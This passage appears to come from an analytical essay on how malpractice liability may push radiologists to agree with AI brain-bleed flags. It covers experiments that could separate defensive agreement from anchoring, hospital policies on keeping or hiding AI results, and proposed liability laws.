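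The legal incentive is much weaker when the software raises no flag, because reporting a bleed on an unflagged scan carries little legal risk. Still, participants who knew that the software's negative results were nearly always right were more forgiving when it and the radiologist both missed a bleed. That could somewhat reassure a radiologist hesitating over a faint streak.

The size of *L* in practice is unknown. The vignettes begin after a patient has been harmed and has sued, so they don't measure how often an overridden flag leads to a lawsuit. The researchers also did not observe any radiologists. Defensive agreement depends on what radiologists believe about the risk of being sued, and about a third of the surveyed teleradiologists felt legally exposed when they overrode the AI.

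### Telling defensive agreement from anchoring

A flag can anchor radiologists even if they have no fear of a lawsuit. The flag makes the streak look more like blood to them, and they sincerely report a bleed. A defensive radiologist sees the streak no differently because of the flag, but reports a bleed for fear of a lawsuit. The two reports could be identical, so it's hard to tell from a hospital's records alone which happened.

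In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, most of the rise in false calls remained even when readers expected the labels to be deleted. However, those readers faced no lawsuits, so fear of being sued may matter more at work.

In a better experiment, each radiologist would give both a formal report that stays on file and a confidential estimate of the chance of a bleed for every scan. If a false flag changes the report but not the estimate, the radiologist is agreeing defensively. If it changes the report and raises the estimate, the flag has changed what the radiologist believes. Writing the report could alter the confidential estimate, so researchers would need to vary which came first. They could also tell some of the radiologists that a lawyer would review every disagreement with the software. That should increase defensive agreement, but there is no obvious reason for it to strengthen anchoring.

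Changes in the law could provide evidence of defensive agreement in ordinary practice. If one state protected radiologists who override AI, researchers could compare false reports on flagged scans there with those in a similar state that didn't. A drop only in the state that changed its law would point to defensive agreement. Phrases in reports such as "cannot exclude a small bleed" would be weaker evidence, because a radiologist with honest doubts would use them too.

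### What the record would show

A hospital that hides its flags, as Geisinger did, protects the radiologist from being accused of ignoring one. But if the hospital stores the result, a patient's lawyer may find it and argue that the software had detected the bleed and nobody told the radiologist. That could move the blame from the radiologist to the hospital. Neither mock-jury study included a hidden flag, so we can only guess how jurors would react.

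Deleting the results is also risky. Ridley's *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* quotes the radiologist Eliot Siegel on software marks on mammograms. He warns that a hospital may struggle to defend in court the loss of information that helped make a diagnosis. His warning applies more clearly to a flag the radiologist saw than to a hidden one. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn, a lawyer, decides what belongs in the legal medical record by asking whether the AI output materially informed a clinical decision. A hidden flag changes when the radiologist reads the scan but in principle not how they read it, so it might fall outside the record, though it could still survive in the software's logs.

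The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* leaves these choices largely to each practice. It says practices should have a policy on keeping or purging AI results and should consider whether radiologists should report disagreements with the software. It says they may also track how often radiologists override it. The document cautions against its use as a legal standard. Tracking overrides could help a radiologist's defence, though it might look dangerous to the radiologist, because it could show that overrides are common even when radiologists read correctly. In the Veterans Affairs network, a radiologist who judged every flag perfectly would have overridden 79% of them.

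A display that shows the flag only after the radiologist has read the scan leaves the most useful evidence, a dated opinion that the flag could not have influenced. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Radiology Workflow*, published by the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, calls it acceptable for the radiologist to interpret the scan first while AI runs in the background. The second mock-jury study suggests that jurors would approve of this approach, but Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer.

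The record of a first opinion can also hurt the radiologist. A radiologist might first report a possible bleed, see that the software found nothing, and change the report to normal. If the patient had a bleed, the file shows that the radiologist found it and then dismissed it. The vignettes covered only a radiologist who gave the same answer twice. This kind of display would therefore best protect radiologists who stick to their first opinion, which could discourage some from correcting a real mistake.

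New laws could make radiologists more or less likely to agree with the software to avoid liability, depending on whom the laws protect. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. If courts applied that protection to a radiologist who accepted a false flag but not to one who overrode a correct flag, agreeing with the software would become even safer legally.
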